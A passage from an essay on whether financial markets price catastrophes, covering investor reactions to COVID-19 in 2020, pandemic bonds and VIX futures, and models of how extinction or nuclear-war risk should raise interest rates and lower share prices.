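The captain of a Soviet submarine believed that American ships were attacking him and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, noticed only by chance that the Americans were signalling an apology. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said four decades later that "it was luck that prevented nuclear war".

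McNamara's view is a personal judgment of the risk. He knew much more in 2003 than in 1962, but people who have lived through a narrow escape may exaggerate how narrow it was. If he was right, the true chance of war was well above what share prices implied, and investors would have underestimated the danger even though they made no mistake with the information they had.

The submarine incident and the stray U-2 flight took place on Saturday 27 October, probably the most dangerous day of the crisis. The New York Stock Exchange was closed, so there are no share prices for that day, and by the time trading resumed on Monday, Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles.

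## Were markets slow to price COVID-19 in early 2020?

The COVID-19 pandemic is a fairer test than the Cuban missile crisis of whether investors price a disaster once the facts are public. The American government kept the missile sites secret for a week in October 1962, but anyone could follow the number of COVID-19 cases from day to day in early 2020, and the New York exchange never closed for the pandemic. In January 2020, investors began to mark down companies that did business with China. But they kept buying other shares, and the S&P 500 reached a record on 19 February, almost four weeks after China sealed off Wuhan. It then lost a third of its value in 23 trading days. Investors look slow, but how slow depends on how likely a worldwide outbreak would have seemed to a sensible person in early February.

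### What people knew, and when

| Date | News | S&P 500 close |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Last trading day before China confirms that the virus spreads between people | 3,330 |
| 21 January | First confirmed American case | 3,321 |
| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan | 3,326 |
| 30 January | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency | 3,284 |
| 31 January | The United States bars most foreigners who have recently been in China | 3,226 |
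| 19 February | Record close | 3,386 |
| 24 February | First trading day after Italy locks down almost 50,000 people | 3,226 |
| 28 February | Outbreaks growing in Italy, Iran and South Korea | 2,954 |
| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 2,741 |
| 12 March | First trading day after the United States restricts travel from Europe | 2,481 |
| 23 March | The Federal Reserve announces support for lending to large companies | 2,237 |
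| 17 April | Much of the American economy still shut | 2,875 |
| 18 August | First close above the February record | 3,390 |

The index fell 33.9% from its record to its low on 23 March. In a small scare in January, shares had lost 3.1% in two weeks, but they regained all of it by 5 February. The main fall began with news of the outbreak in Italy. Shares lost 11.5% in the last week of February, and more than a third of the total decline came before March. Part of the later decline was due to an oil price war, which broke out on the weekend of 7 March. The index fell 7.6% on Monday 9 March.

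Investors were not alone in focusing on other risks. Ramelli and Wagner (2020), in *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19*, note that when the World Economic Forum published its yearly list of global risks on 15 January, the five it considered most likely were all environmental. The Forum ranked infectious disease tenth for impact and considered it quite unlikely.

### Companies that did business with China

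Ramelli and Wagner studied which American companies' shares investors had sold, and when. They looked at the non-financial companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers about 98% of the value of American shares. They measured each company's dependence on China by counting how often its annual report mentioned buying or selling there.

They then removed the market's effect from each share's return. If a share usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and the market falls 5%, the share should fall 6%. If the share falls 8% instead, its abnormal return is -2%. They compared companies within the same industry. The table shows how much abnormal returns differed between companies that were a typical distance (one standard deviation) apart on each trait.

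| Higher level of | 21 January to 21 February | 24 February to 20 March |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings with China | −1.7% | no clear effect |
| Revenue from abroad | −1.5% | no clear effect |
| Debt | no clear effect | −4.1% |
| Cash | no clear effect | +3.3% |

Investors were pricing the virus a month before the market fell, but they treated it as a problem for trade with China. Between 2 January and 21 February, companies with any dealings there did 3.7% worse than similar companies without them. Investors did not start to ask which companies could survive a long loss of income until the last week of February. Managers changed their minds at about the same time. United Airlines was the first company to discuss the virus on a call with analysts, on 22 January. By late February about 30% of such calls mentioned it, and by the second week of March almost all did.

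Ramelli and Wagner also found a small effect between 2 and 17 January, before China confirmed that the virus could spread between people. They suggest that sophisticated investors were already following the news from Wuhan. That is possible, but the period has only twelve trading days. The United States and China also signed a trade agreement during this period, which should have helped exporters to China but makes it harder to say why their shares moved.

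Investors in China reacted more crudely. Shares in Shanghai fell almost 3% on the last trading day before the Lunar New Year holiday, when the government locked down Wuhan. When trading resumed on 3 February, they fell about 8% in a day, and nearly 3,000 stocks fell by the daily limit, according to *COVID-19 and financial market response in China*.

Abnormal returns compare companies with each other, so they cannot show whether investors judged the overall danger correctly. In 1962, investors also marked down the companies that seemed most exposed, but it remained unclear whether they were frightened enough.

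### What chance of a pandemic fitted the price?

On 3 February the S&P 500 closed 2.4% below its level of 17 January. Suppose that the virus caused all of this fall, and that investors expected a severe pandemic to lower share prices by 34%, as this one eventually did. The chance they saw was then about

2.4% / 34% = 7%.

If investors expected a severe pandemic to cost only 20%, the same price implied a 12% chance of one. If they expected it to cost 10%, the implied chance was 24%. All of these figures would be lower if investors disliked risk.

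By 19 February the index was 1.7% above its January level, but it might have risen further without the virus. If it would have gained 4% without a pandemic, it was about 2.2% below that level, and the implied chance was still between 6% and 7%.

The evidence at the time was mixed on whether 7% was reasonable. The WHO's report of 2 February listed 14,557 cases and 305 deaths, all but one of the deaths in China. That was far more cases than the roughly 8,100 in the whole SARS epidemic of 2003, which a related virus had caused. On the other hand, investors who had sold during earlier outbreaks had mostly regretted it. *Pandemic or panic* reports that the MSCI index of Chinese shares fell 8.6% as SARS spread and then gained 30.9% in three months. Brazilian shares fell about 3% when the Zika virus spread in 2016 and gained 35.4% in the next three months. Most of that Brazilian rise probably had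 nothing to do with Zika, but an investor looking back in 2020 would have seen that shares had usually recovered after such scares.

These conditions also favor disaster myopia, because the last pandemic to kill on a large scale in rich countries was half a century earlier. Investors could have arrived at 7% either by weighing the risk rationally or by forgetting how bad pandemics can be, and we can't tell which from the price.

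### What investors could learn from 1918

The other unknown was how much a pandemic would cost shareholders, and here history was misleading. In *The Unprecedented Stock Market Impact of COVID-19*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues checked how newspapers explained every day since 1900 when American shares moved by more than 2.5%. Journalists blamed infectious disease for none of the more than 1,100 such days before 24 February 2020. From that date to the end of April, they attributed 24 of the 27 such days to COVID-19 or the government's response to it.

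The gap in the earlier record includes the influenza of 1918–19, which killed about 675,000 Americans, or one in 150. Morningstar's *Almost nobody knew* notes that shares rose in 1918, when the disease was at its deadliest. The Dow Jones index was higher in late October, near the peak of deaths in New York, than at the start of the month.

The First World War makes share prices during the 1918 pandemic hard to interpret. Germany asked for an armistice in early October, and relief at the coming peace may have outweighed the effect of the disease. But the pandemics of 1957–58 and 1968 also had only mild effects on share prices, and neither coincided with the end of a world war.

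Baker and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 hurt share prices much more than the 1918 influenza did because governments restricted business and people chose to stay at home, in an economy that had come to depend on services. Deaths cannot explain the difference, since the 1918 influenza killed a larger share of the population than COVID-19 could have killed by March 2020.

If this is right, an investor in early February had to foresee both that the virus would spread and that Western governments would respond by closing shops, restaurants and airports, which they had not done on this scale in any earlier pandemic. Someone who was sure the virus would spread, but expected governments to respond as they had to the 1968 flu pandemic, would have kept her shares. Italy's lockdown was news on both points, because it showed that the virus had spread beyond China and that a democracy would copy China's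 methods.

Expectations of growth moved at the same time. In *Coronavirus* (2020), Niels Gormsen and Ralph Koijen studied dividend futures, contracts that fix a price today for the dividends that the companies in an index will pay in a given year. These futures are easier to interpret than shares, whose prices depend on all future dividends. By 18 March, Gormsen and Koijen's forecast of growth in American dividends was down 28%. In a summary of their work, they date the start of the deterioration to Italy's lockdown. So the futures prices, too, contain no sign that investors in early February foresaw a recession.

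### A direct price for pandemic risk

Share prices depend on many things besides disease. The World Bank's pandemic bonds were closer to a pure bet on a pandemic. It created them after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 showed how slowly money reached poor countries in an outbreak. In June 2017 the World Bank (2017) sold $320 million of these bonds. If one of several diseases spread far enough, bondholders would lose some or all of their money, and what they lost would go to the affected countries. The safer bonds, worth $225 million, paid 6.5 percentage points above LIBOR, then the standard interest rate for loans between banks. The riskier ones, worth $95 million, paid 11.1 points above it.

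According to Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in a trade directory of such bonds, a risk-modelling company estimated the chance of a loss at 4.9% for the safer bonds and 9.4% for the riskier ones, with expected losses of 3.6% and 7.7% of the sum invested. Such figures normally refer to one year. If these do, buyers of the riskier bonds were paid about 1.4 times their expected loss. That is modest compared with the corporate bonds in the first section, and investors ordered far more of the World Bank's bonds than it had to sell.

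Several conditions had to hold before holders lost anything. For the riskier bonds, as Artemis' *Coronavirus pressure on pandemic cat bond rises as virus spreads* describes them, these were:

- more than 250 confirmed deaths in total;
- more than 20 deaths in at least one country outside the one where the outbreak began;
- an outbreak lasting at least twelve weeks, which in this case meant until 23 March;
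- a growing number of new cases in the poorer countries that the scheme covered.

The loss started at 37.5% and rose to 100% if more than 2,500 people died and the outbreak killed more than 20 people in each of more than eight other countries. The safer bonds lost money only if more than 2,500 people died, and their holders could lose at most 16.67% from a coronavirus.

The table compares quoted prices for the riskier bonds with the S&P 500.

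| Date | Riskier bonds, cents on the dollar | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | about 70 | 3,249 |
| 17 February | average bid about 45, some near 70 | 3,380 (14 February) |
| 26–27 February | 45 to 70, depending on the source | 2,979 (27 February) |
| 2 March | some bids as low as 5 | 3,090 |
| 11 March | under 10 | 2,741 |
| 17 April | 0, after the ruling that holders had lost everything | 2,875 |

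The price of 70 cents in early February still mostly reflected an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, during which the bonds had fallen as low as 40 cents, rather than the new coronavirus. Artemis' *No coronavirus price response from World Bank's pandemic cat bond yet* quotes Plenum Investments, a Swiss fund that held the safer bonds, as saying that neither kind had reacted to the virus. Plenum thought a loss on its own bonds unlikely because that would require at least 2,500 deaths, but the WHO had confirmed 2,700 by 25 February.

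Ignoring interest, a price of 70 cents on 3 February implied a 30% chance of a total loss, if buyers expected either that or full repayment. Including the coupons of about 6 cents due before the bonds matured in July raises that chance to about 35%. But this is the chance of a loss from any disease the bonds covered, including Ebola. If Ebola accounted for the whole 30-cent discount, the price implied no chance of a loss from the coronavirus. The bond price was therefore consistent with a chance of a severe pandemic anywhere from zero to about a third. That range includes the 7% implied by share prices but is too wide to make that estimate more precise.

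The change over the next two weeks is more informative. Artemis' *Pandemic cat bond secondary price reacts as coronavirus cases rise* reports that the average bid had dropped to about 45 cents by 17 February, while American shares were climbing to their record. Some disaster insurance specialists were evidently becoming alarmed when most shareholders were not. Bidders offering 5 cents on 2 March must have thought it nearly certain that the outbreak would kill people in many countries, yet the S&P 500 closed that day only 9% below its peak.

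This comparison is limited because a pandemic far milder than one that would ruin American companies could wipe out the bonds, so the two prices can differ without contradicting each other. The bonds also weren't listed on an exchange, so investors relied on quotes from a handful of dealers, and those quotes disagreed (Claims Journal, 2020). In mid-February some brokers still quoted the riskier bonds near 70 cents on the dollar, while Insurance Insider ILS's *Pandemic bond marked down on coronavirus fears* gives an average in the 60s.

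In early March, some bids for the safer bonds even fell to between 75 and 80 cents on the dollar, which is hard to justify. Holders could lose at most 16.67 cents to the coronavirus, so they would get back at least 83 cents, plus interest, unless an influenza pandemic arrived in the same few months. By 11 March the price was back at about 85 cents, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The bids were probably low because hardly anyone wanted to buy, and in a market this small a quoted price can be a poor guide to a bond's value.

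On 9 April, a month after the WHO had declared a pandemic, the company that applied the bonds' rules found that cases in the poorer countries were not yet growing fast enough to trigger a payout. A second calculation, on 17 April, showed that growth had reached the required rate on 31 March. Holders of the riskier bonds lost all their principal, and holders of the safer ones lost a sixth. The bonds and a parallel set of contracts paid out about $196 million in total. By then, holders of the riskier bonds had collected roughly 35 cents of interest for each dollar they lost.

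### Cheap insurance in March

Investors could also protect themselves against market turbulence in general by buying VIX futures. The VIX is an index, calculated from option prices, of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to fluctuate over the next month. VIX futures fix a price today for the level of the index on a later date. *Volatility markets underreacted to the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Cheng, 2020) compared these futures with a statistical forecast based only on the past behaviour of the VIX, which tends to drift back towards its average of about 20 after a shock. Cheng re-estimated the forecast every day from the data then available, so it contained no hindsight.

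Buyers of VIX futures normally pay more than the model's forecast, because the futures pay off when shares fall and so are a kind of insurance. In late February and March 2020 they paid less. On 2 March the VIX was 33 and the model's forecast for 18 March was 30, but futures for that date cost 26. On 12 March the VIX jumped from 54 to 75. The forecast rose to 65, and the same futures cost 58. The futures settled at 70. A trader who bought the April contract at the end of February would have doubled her money in a month.

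A four-point difference could be an error in the model. Cheng's stronger evidence is that the same pattern appears throughout the history of these futures since 2004, including in autumn 2008. When futures were cheap relative to the forecast, their prices later tended to rise by about as much as the gap implied. Buying them when they were cheap and selling when they were expensive earned 3.5% a month after adjusting for market risk and trading costs, with a t-statistic of 2.3. In the published article, the futures stay below the forecast until mid-April.

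Cheng's study is the most careful demonstration that some prices were wrong at the time. But it shows only that traders were slow to accept how long a panic would last once it had started. The VIX closed at about 14 on 19 February, and Cheng's model could not have predicted the virus from the index's past values.

### Did the delay refute efficient markets?

Some people saw the danger before share prices fell. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, asked how markets should respond to a looming pandemic on 17 February, two days before shares' record high. He had long believed in efficient markets, but by mid-March he was wondering whether investors fail to respond properly to certain unusual events. Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, made a large profit by betting that shares would fall. Scott Sumner, who defends the efficient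 market hypothesis, described both cases on Econlib and admitted that he had been wrong about the virus in early February.

The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman made the most famous trade. In February his firm, Pershing Square, bought credit default swaps, contracts that gain value when investors become more worried that companies will default. In GuruFocus' *Bill Ackman's Pershing Square Releases Another Letter to Investors*, he explains that he preferred this to selling his shares because he expected the companies to recover eventually. According to CIO's *Ackman Scored $2.6 Billion on Bond Bets as Markets Sank*, the swaps cost about $27 million and had brought in $2.6 billion by the time he sold the last of them on 23 March.

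That is 96 times the cost, but the ratio doesn't show that credit investors saw only about a 1% chance of such a crisis. The $27 million covered just the few weeks he held the contracts. If the crisis had taken a year to arrive, he would have kept paying, and if investors had grown calmer, he could have lost money on the contracts themselves. Still, the price of protection was clearly low for a month in which the virus had already paralysed much of China.

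Defenders of efficient markets reply that we hear about Ackman because he won. Suppose 2,000 professional investors each insure against one disaster a year, chosen from a list of forty. When one of the forty happens, about fifty investors will seem to have foreseen it, even if all of them chose at random. According to Morningstar's article, very few fund managers escaped the fall, fewer than in the crash of October 1987. If the danger had been obvious from public information, more of them would probably have sold.

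Selection bias is a weaker explanation for what happened next. Pershing Square announced its hedges on 3 March, when the S&P 500 was 11% below its record high. Anyone who copied the trade that day would still have had it in place before the index fell a further 26%.

*Did LessWrong call COVID-19 early*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that LessWrong's warnings were not early at all. Shops in several North American cities had already sold out of face masks in January 2020. LessWrong's first post on the virus came well after that, took a cautious tone and recommended vitamins, and the next one appeared on 5 February. If this is right, the people who bought masks in January deserve more of the credit, and LessWrong's writers were at best a few weeks ahead of the stock market. But a few weeks were enough to make a great deal of money, which public information should not allow under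 the efficient-market hypothesis.

The defenders' best argument is that the probability of a severe pandemic really did jump. Until late February there was a real prospect that China would contain the virus, as it had contained SARS, and perhaps that no large outbreak would follow elsewhere. If a severe pandemic would cut share prices by 34%, the fall in the last week of February means that investors raised their estimate of its probability by about 34 percentage points in five days. That week's news of uncontrolled outbreaks in Italy, Iran and South Korea could justify an increase that large. *COVID-19 and financial market response in China* describes work by Laura Alfaro and colleagues, who found that share prices kept responding to projected infections afterwards, falling by 4% to 11% when the projection doubled.

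This defence works only if 7% was a fair estimate in early February. Those who sold early thought it was much too low. If the fair chance was 30%, shares should have been about 10% lower, and buyers made a serious mistake. Settling this would require comparing share prices with forecasts by informed people who ignored those prices, similar to the Slate columnist's odds on the Iraq war. No study of 2020 has made that comparison.

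Later statistical work does not settle the question either. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the financial market efficiency* (2025) reviews many tests and finds that efficiency often deteriorated during the pandemic, though less so in China. *Examining the Dynamic Asset Market Linkages under the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* (2021) finds that efficiency improved immediately after the WHO's announcement of 11 March. Such tests mostly check whether past prices help to predict later ones. If every investor had ignored the virus until the outbreak in Italy, prices before then could still have been unpredictable from their own past, and the market would have passed these tests.

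There is some evidence that investors neglected the risk of pandemics before COVID-19. *Disaster Resilience and Asset Prices* (2020) used option prices to estimate the returns that investors expected from different companies. After the outbreak, investors accepted lower returns on companies that could cope well with a pandemic, which means they were now paying for protection. But they may only have been worried about how long the current pandemic would last.

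### Was the March fall too large?

The index gained more than 28% between 23 March and 17 April, while deaths were still rising. By August, six months after its February peak, it had set a new record. Either investors were right about the long-run value of American companies in February and panicked in March, or something changed in late March.

Lower dividends cannot explain the size of the fall. In early 2020 shares paid about 2% of their price in dividends each year, so the next ten years of dividends made up only about 18% of a share's value. If companies had cut dividends by a fifth for a decade and then returned them to normal, shares should have lost less than 4% of their value.

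Dividend futures lead to a similar conclusion. Their price can fall because investors expect lower dividends or because they demand a larger premium for risk. Suppose investors expect a dividend of $60 in two years and demand a premium of 3% a year. Ignoring interest, they pay $56.60. If they then expect $52 and demand 8%, they pay $44.60. The price falls by 21%, but the expected dividend falls by only 13%. So unless premiums have shrunk, expected dividends can't have fallen by a larger percentage than the price. In June, Gormsen and Koijen put this limit at 18% for American dividends two years ahead and 25% for European ones.

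Most of the fall in share prices must then have come from a higher risk premium or from fear of permanent damage. If investors in a share that yields 2% start to require an extra percentage point of return every year, its price falls by a third. A rise of that size is plausible for mid-March, and it can reverse just as quickly.

Government support is the obvious reason for the market's recovery. On 23 March the Federal Reserve announced that it would lend to large companies and buy their bonds, and four days later a $2 trillion relief bill became law. That week, Ramelli and Wagner found, investors reversed about a sixth of the penalty they had placed on companies with a lot of debt, and about a quarter of the reward for holding cash. The rescue should have made debt less dangerous and cash less valuable, so it clearly mattered, but most of the penalty and reward remained. Gormsen and Koijen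 found that news of the stimulus raised share prices and expectations of long-term growth, but did little to raise expected growth over the next year or two. Investors still expected a deep recession, but seem to have worried less that it would do lasting harm.

The low price in March could have been reasonable even though the market recovered quickly. If investors on 20 March saw an even chance of a successful rescue, which would take the index to 2,900, and a financial collapse, which would take it to 1,700, they would have priced it at 2,300, almost exactly where it closed. The rescue came and the index rose to 2,900, so in hindsight the price looks like panic. This is another example of the peso problem, with the feared disaster being a collapse that governments averted instead of a devaluation. On this view, the recovery is also poor evidence that investors were right to stay calm in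 February, because it depended on a rescue that nobody had yet decided to carry out.

Robert Shiller (2020), in *Understanding the pandemic stock market*, was less willing to credit investors with such reasoning. He divided the episode into three phases and saw real news in each, but thought that prices rarely respond to news promptly and logically. In the recovery, he argued, people bought because they feared missing further gains. The safer pandemic bonds support him to some extent, since for a few days investors could apparently buy them for less than the lowest value the coronavirus could leave them with. Shares have no such minimum, so nobody can show in the same way that the S&P 500 was too low at 2,237.

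## Can a price reflect an event after which nobody collects?

Bill Ackman could collect $2.6 billion on a bet in March 2020 because the financial system kept working during the pandemic. A trader who bet correctly on human extinction could neither be paid nor spend the money. Some economists conclude that we can learn little about such an event from asset prices. Others reply that people who expect the world to end will save less, which should raise interest rates beforehand. The reply is sound in theory, but each investor has only a small incentive to act on it.

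### Nothing to buy

During the North Korean tensions of August 2017, the economist Alex Tabarrok asked what investors who feared nuclear war would buy after selling their shares. His post, reprinted by FEE as *Can You Short the Apocalypse?* (2017), contrasts nuclear war with an expected dividend cut at IBM. Investors who expect the cut sell IBM and buy one of many other assets, and IBM's price falls. After a nuclear war, bond markets would probably not exist, claims to land might be unenforceable, and even cash might be useless. Gold coins and canned goods could help, but only if the buyer survived to use them.

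Investors could also spend everything at once. Tabarrok thinks few would enjoy it much, because each extra treat gives less pleasure than the one before. If the war never came, they would have wasted a lifetime's savings, whereas an investor who is wrong about IBM loses very little. Tabarrok concludes that news of a higher risk of nuclear war is mostly useless to investors, who may as well ignore it when they trade, so calm markets did not reassure him.

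Scott Sumner agreed on Econlib, but he disliked the emphasis on selling. He argued that a share's price moves when people change how much they value it relative to other assets such as cash, even if hardly anyone trades. If there is a 10% chance that a war will destroy everything next week, shares and money in the bank both lose 10% of their expected value, so a share still exchanges for the same number of dollars.

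Peter Berezin, an investment strategist, based his advice on similar reasoning in a BCA Research note, *Rising Risk Of A Nuclear Apocalypse*, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to The Week's *Threats of nuclear war are the last thing the economy needed*, he put the chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war within 12 months at 10%, with a huge margin of error, and advised investors to stay "bullish on stocks" over the same period.

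In an interview with eFinancialCareers, *Ex-Goldman Sachs economist* (2022), Berezin said that no investment could protect anyone against a nuclear war, so investors should prepare for the 90% chance that it would not happen. He expected a brief panic, which would be a good time to buy shares. He had also bought a couple of bottles of potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine.

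The economist Willem Buiter (2022) objected that the chance of a war that ends all dividends lowers what a share is worth, even if nobody can insure against such a war. Suppose a share would be worth $100 without the risk of war, and there is a 10% chance of war this year. Its fair price is $90, and someone who buys at that price gains 11% if the risk passes. But if other investors are ignoring the risk, the share still costs $100, and a buyer gains nothing if the risk passes and loses 10% if the others start to take it seriously.

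Berezin's advice therefore works best if share prices already include the risk he tells investors to ignore. Buiter thought they did not, and in his article, which the Daily Maverick republished in full, he calls this an "apocalypse-denial bubble" that could burst without a war.

### How extinction risk should raise interest rates

Buiter adds that the same risk should lower the value of government debt. If so, he and Sumner can both be right. If a war would destroy both shares and bonds, neither has to lose value relative to the other, but both should lose value relative to goods that people can consume now. The real interest rate measures how much future consumption people can get by giving up some consumption now. People who doubt that there will be a future should demand a higher rate before they lend.

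Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use a standard rule to show how much higher. It rests on these assumptions:

- Everyone is alike and expects the same yearly hazard of extinction, h.
- The benefit of an extra dollar is C^(−γ), where C is this year's spending and γ measures aversion to uneven consumption. In standard models the same number measures dislike of risk.
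- People are impatient, so they discount later benefits at a rate ρ per year.
- Extinction leaves nothing that they value, including heirs.
- They can borrow and lend freely at a real interest rate r, and borrowers always repay unless the world ends.
- Consumption grows at a known rate g, whatever happens to interest rates.

Lending a dollar for a year means giving up a benefit of C^(−γ) now. It returns e^r dollars next year, when consumption will be C × e^g. Impatience reduces the value of that return by a factor of e^(−ρ), and the chance of being alive to enjoy it is e^(−h). If lending were the better choice, everyone would want to lend more, and the interest rate would fall until both choices were equally good:

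C^(−γ) = e^(r − ρ − h) × (C × e^g)^(−γ).

Dividing both sides by C^(−γ) and taking logarithms gives 0 = r − ρ − h − γg, so

real interest rate = ρ + (γ × g) + h.

With impatience of 1%, growth of 1% and γ at 1, the rate without extinction risk is 2%, which Chow and colleagues consider close to the level in rich countries. Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds one point to the rate, just as a one-point rise in impatience would.

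Barro (2005), in *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, reaches the same result in a model that also includes shares. A risk of the end of the world raises expected returns on shares and safe debt by the same amount, so the premium on shares does not change. This agrees with Sumner's point about relative prices, but in Barro's model prices still reflect the danger.

The lender earns the higher returns only as long as the world survives. The average return over every outcome, including extinction, is no higher than before. But any historian who studies the returns will live in a world that survived, so the extra interest will look like free money, and later data can't solve this peso problem.

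### What a 20% chance would do to prices

Suppose investors come to believe that there is a 20% chance of extinction within 30 years. The chance of surviving that long is 80%, so

h = −ln(0.80) / 30 = 0.74% a year.

The real interest rate rises from 2% to 2.74%. An inflation-protected bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses 20% of its price, which is the chance that nobody will be there to receive the payment. A similar ten-year bond loses 7%.

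A share that sells for 20 times its yearly dividend has a dividend yield of 5%. If the risk premium and expected dividend growth stay the same, the yield has to rise to 5.74%, so the price falls by 13%, to 17.4 times the dividend. This assumes that the danger continues at the same rate for ever, but the price would still fall to 17.9 times the dividend if all danger ended after 30 years.

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Yearly hazard, and rise in real interest rates | Share price, in yearly dividends |
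|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20.0 |
| 1% | 0.03 points | 19.9 |
| 5% | 0.17 points | 19.3 |
| 20% | 0.74 points | 17.4 |
| 50% | 2.31 points | 13.7 |

Extinction risk lowers share prices more when shares are expensive relative to earnings, because more of their value comes from distant dividends. In Barro's model, a yearly extinction risk of 1% lowers the price of shares by 21%, from 24.7 to 19.6 times earnings.

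An increase of 0.74 points would be obvious if it happened in a week, but easy to miss if it took ten years. Barro reports that between 1997 and early 2005 the real yield on ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds ranged from 1.5% to 4.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Smaller dangers would be even harder to see. In the 2016 note *Doomsday Risk*, Berezin estimated a 50% chance that humanity would be extinct by 2290. Spread evenly over that period, this is a risk of 0.25% a year, which would add a quarter of a point to interest rates and lower the share price in the example from 20 to about 19 times the dividend.

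The calculation also depends on growth staying the same. With γ at 1, the increase would disappear if firms expecting extinction invested less and growth slowed by 0.74 percentage points a year.

### Treasury yields in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is a harder test of the rule because the danger was concentrated in a short period. Finer estimates that graduates saw a 9% chance of nuclear war in a typical crisis, which lasted 0.30 years. That is a hazard rate of about 30% a year.

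If nuclear war meant extinction, the yield on very short-term debt should have risen by about 30 percentage points. A four-week Treasury bill that paid $100 should have lost about $2.30. Yields on longer bonds should have risen less, because the danger would be over within months. A ten-year bond with a single payment should have lost 9% of its price, which would have added about 0.9 percentage points to its yield.

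On the day after Kennedy's address, the four-week yield fell by 0.005 points. Investors may have thought war less likely than the graduates did, but that isn't enough to explain the fall, because even a 1% chance of war over the same period would have added more than 3 points. Changes in expected inflation don't explain the difference either. These were ordinary yields, since the United States had no inflation-protected bonds until 1997, but investors would have had to expect prices to fall at a rate of 30% a year to offset a 30-point rise in the real rate.

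A better explanation is that most Americans expected the country to recover, and poor survivors would badly need any money that the government still paid them. Allowing for this, the change in the interest rate becomes

h × [1 − s × R × (1 − b)^(−γ)],

where s is the chance that the investor survives to collect, R is the fraction of the debt that the government repays and b is the fall in survivors' consumption. Suppose consumption falls by half and γ is 2, so that a dollar is worth four times as much to a survivor as before the war.

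| What investors expect after a war | s × R | Change in short-term yields |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody survives | 0 | +30 points |
| Half survive, and the government repays half | 0.25 | none |
| Half survive, and the government repays 60% | 0.30 | −6 points |
| All survive, and the government repays in full | 1 | −90 points |

Yields could therefore have moved in either direction. But they changed so little that the opposing effects would have had to cancel almost exactly, which would be a strange coincidence. More likely, the investors who set Treasury yields thought war very improbable, or did not act on their fears.

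Barro used a similar argument against Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott, who had claimed that if fear of disaster mattered, real interest rates should have changed with the danger of nuclear war. He replied that this danger combines the risk of a disaster that people survive with the risk of the end of the world. With his preferred numbers, an extra percentage point of yearly risk of a disaster that halves output lowers the safe interest rate by seven points, while an extra point of yearly risk of the end of the world raises it by one. The rate would therefore rise only if the risk of the end of the world grew more than seven times as much as the risk of the smaller disaster.

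Frightened investors also tend to buy government debt, because they expect it to hold its value when other assets do not. Reinhart and Reinhart's *The Fear Factor in Today's Interest Rates* (2017) describes how Treasury yields fall when output collapses, and suggests that fear of such disasters was helping to keep interest rates low. Barro found that ten-year inflation-protected bonds yielded an average of 3.8% before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 2.3% in the years after. He attributes the drop to fear of further disasters, although yields had already been falling for more than a year. Finer adds that when war threatens, a sense of duty may lead investors to treat their government's debt as safer than it is.

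### Would people act on the danger?

The rule requires much smaller changes in spending than in Tabarrok's case of someone who spends everything at once. A woman who has $3 million to spend over 30 years, earns no interest, is not impatient and has a γ of 1 would spend $100,000 a year if there were no danger. With a 20% chance of extinction within the 30 years, her best plan is to spend about $111,600 in the first year and gradually reduce this to about $89,300 in the last.

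The new plan benefits her only about as much as an extra 0.2% of spending, or $200, every year. Any inconvenience, or any doubt about the 20% figure, could easily persuade her not to switch. Even with a 50% chance of extinction, switching is worth only about 2% of her spending. If everyone ignores the danger because the gain is so small, interest rates will not move. Surveys that Joel Slemrod helped run suggest that some people saved less when they feared nuclear war, but they do not show that enough people did so to change interest rates.

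Berezin was right to plan only for the case in which the world survives when choosing which assets to hold, if all of them would become worthless together. The same reasoning fails for the choice between spending and saving. Someone who spends money on a holiday this year enjoys it whether or not the world ends later, but will have less in old age if the world survives. Many people probably fear that more than they regret a missed holiday, and they will go on saving.

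People save partly for their children, who can use the money after an ordinary death. Finer's model allows for this by assuming that an investor who dies in a nuclear war still gets some fraction of the value of later payments, which can represent the benefit to surviving heirs. Heirs who might survive therefore weaken the effect of war risk on interest rates. The risk of extinction should have a larger effect, because the heirs would die too and parents would lose one of their main reasons to save.

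Limits on borrowing are a more serious problem. Someone who bets on extinction can enjoy the winnings only if the other side pays first, which makes the bet a loan. Suppose a lender who sees no danger wants a real return of 2% a year. For $100 today, he needs $181 in 30 years. A borrower who is equally patient but sees a 20% chance of extinction before then would agree to repay up to $226, so both would accept $200. But the borrower plans to spend the money now, so the lender has little reason to believe the borrower will have $200 in 30 years. Without collateral such as a house, the borrower probably won't get the loan.

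Chow and colleagues review models in which people cannot borrow freely. In the simplest of these, interest rates start lower, but extinction risk still raises them by the full amount, because people with savings can save less without having to borrow. This result depends on the fear being widespread among savers. If only a few people are worried, they can sell only what they own, and other investors may buy it at almost the same price.

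Professional traders could move interest rates even if ordinary savers never thought about extinction. A trader could bet against 30-year bonds whose prices don't reflect the danger. If other investors later came to believe there was a 20% chance of extinction, the bonds in the earlier example would lose 20% of their value, and the trader could collect the profit before any extinction happened. If keeping the bet open costs 1% of the bonds' value each year, then to break even on average the trader needs at least a 5% chance each year that other investors will change their minds.

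The trader therefore has to forecast both the danger and what other investors will believe about it. If he were certain of extinction in 2050 but expected nobody else to notice until the final day, he would have no reason to make the bet. Someone who bets on a company's default can be more patient, because the default will pay him even if no other investor ever agreed with him.

### Why smaller catastrophes are easier to price

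The Diff's *How Should You Trade a Nuclear War?* describes an investor in New York who learns that a missile may be on its way. Suppose there is an even chance that the alarm is false, and an American share will be worth $100 if the alarm is false and nothing if the missile hits. An investor in a safe country will pay $50 for a share. The New Yorker will be dead if the missile hits, so if he cares only about his own money, he should be willing to pay almost $100. If he buys at $60 and the alarm is false, he makes $40.

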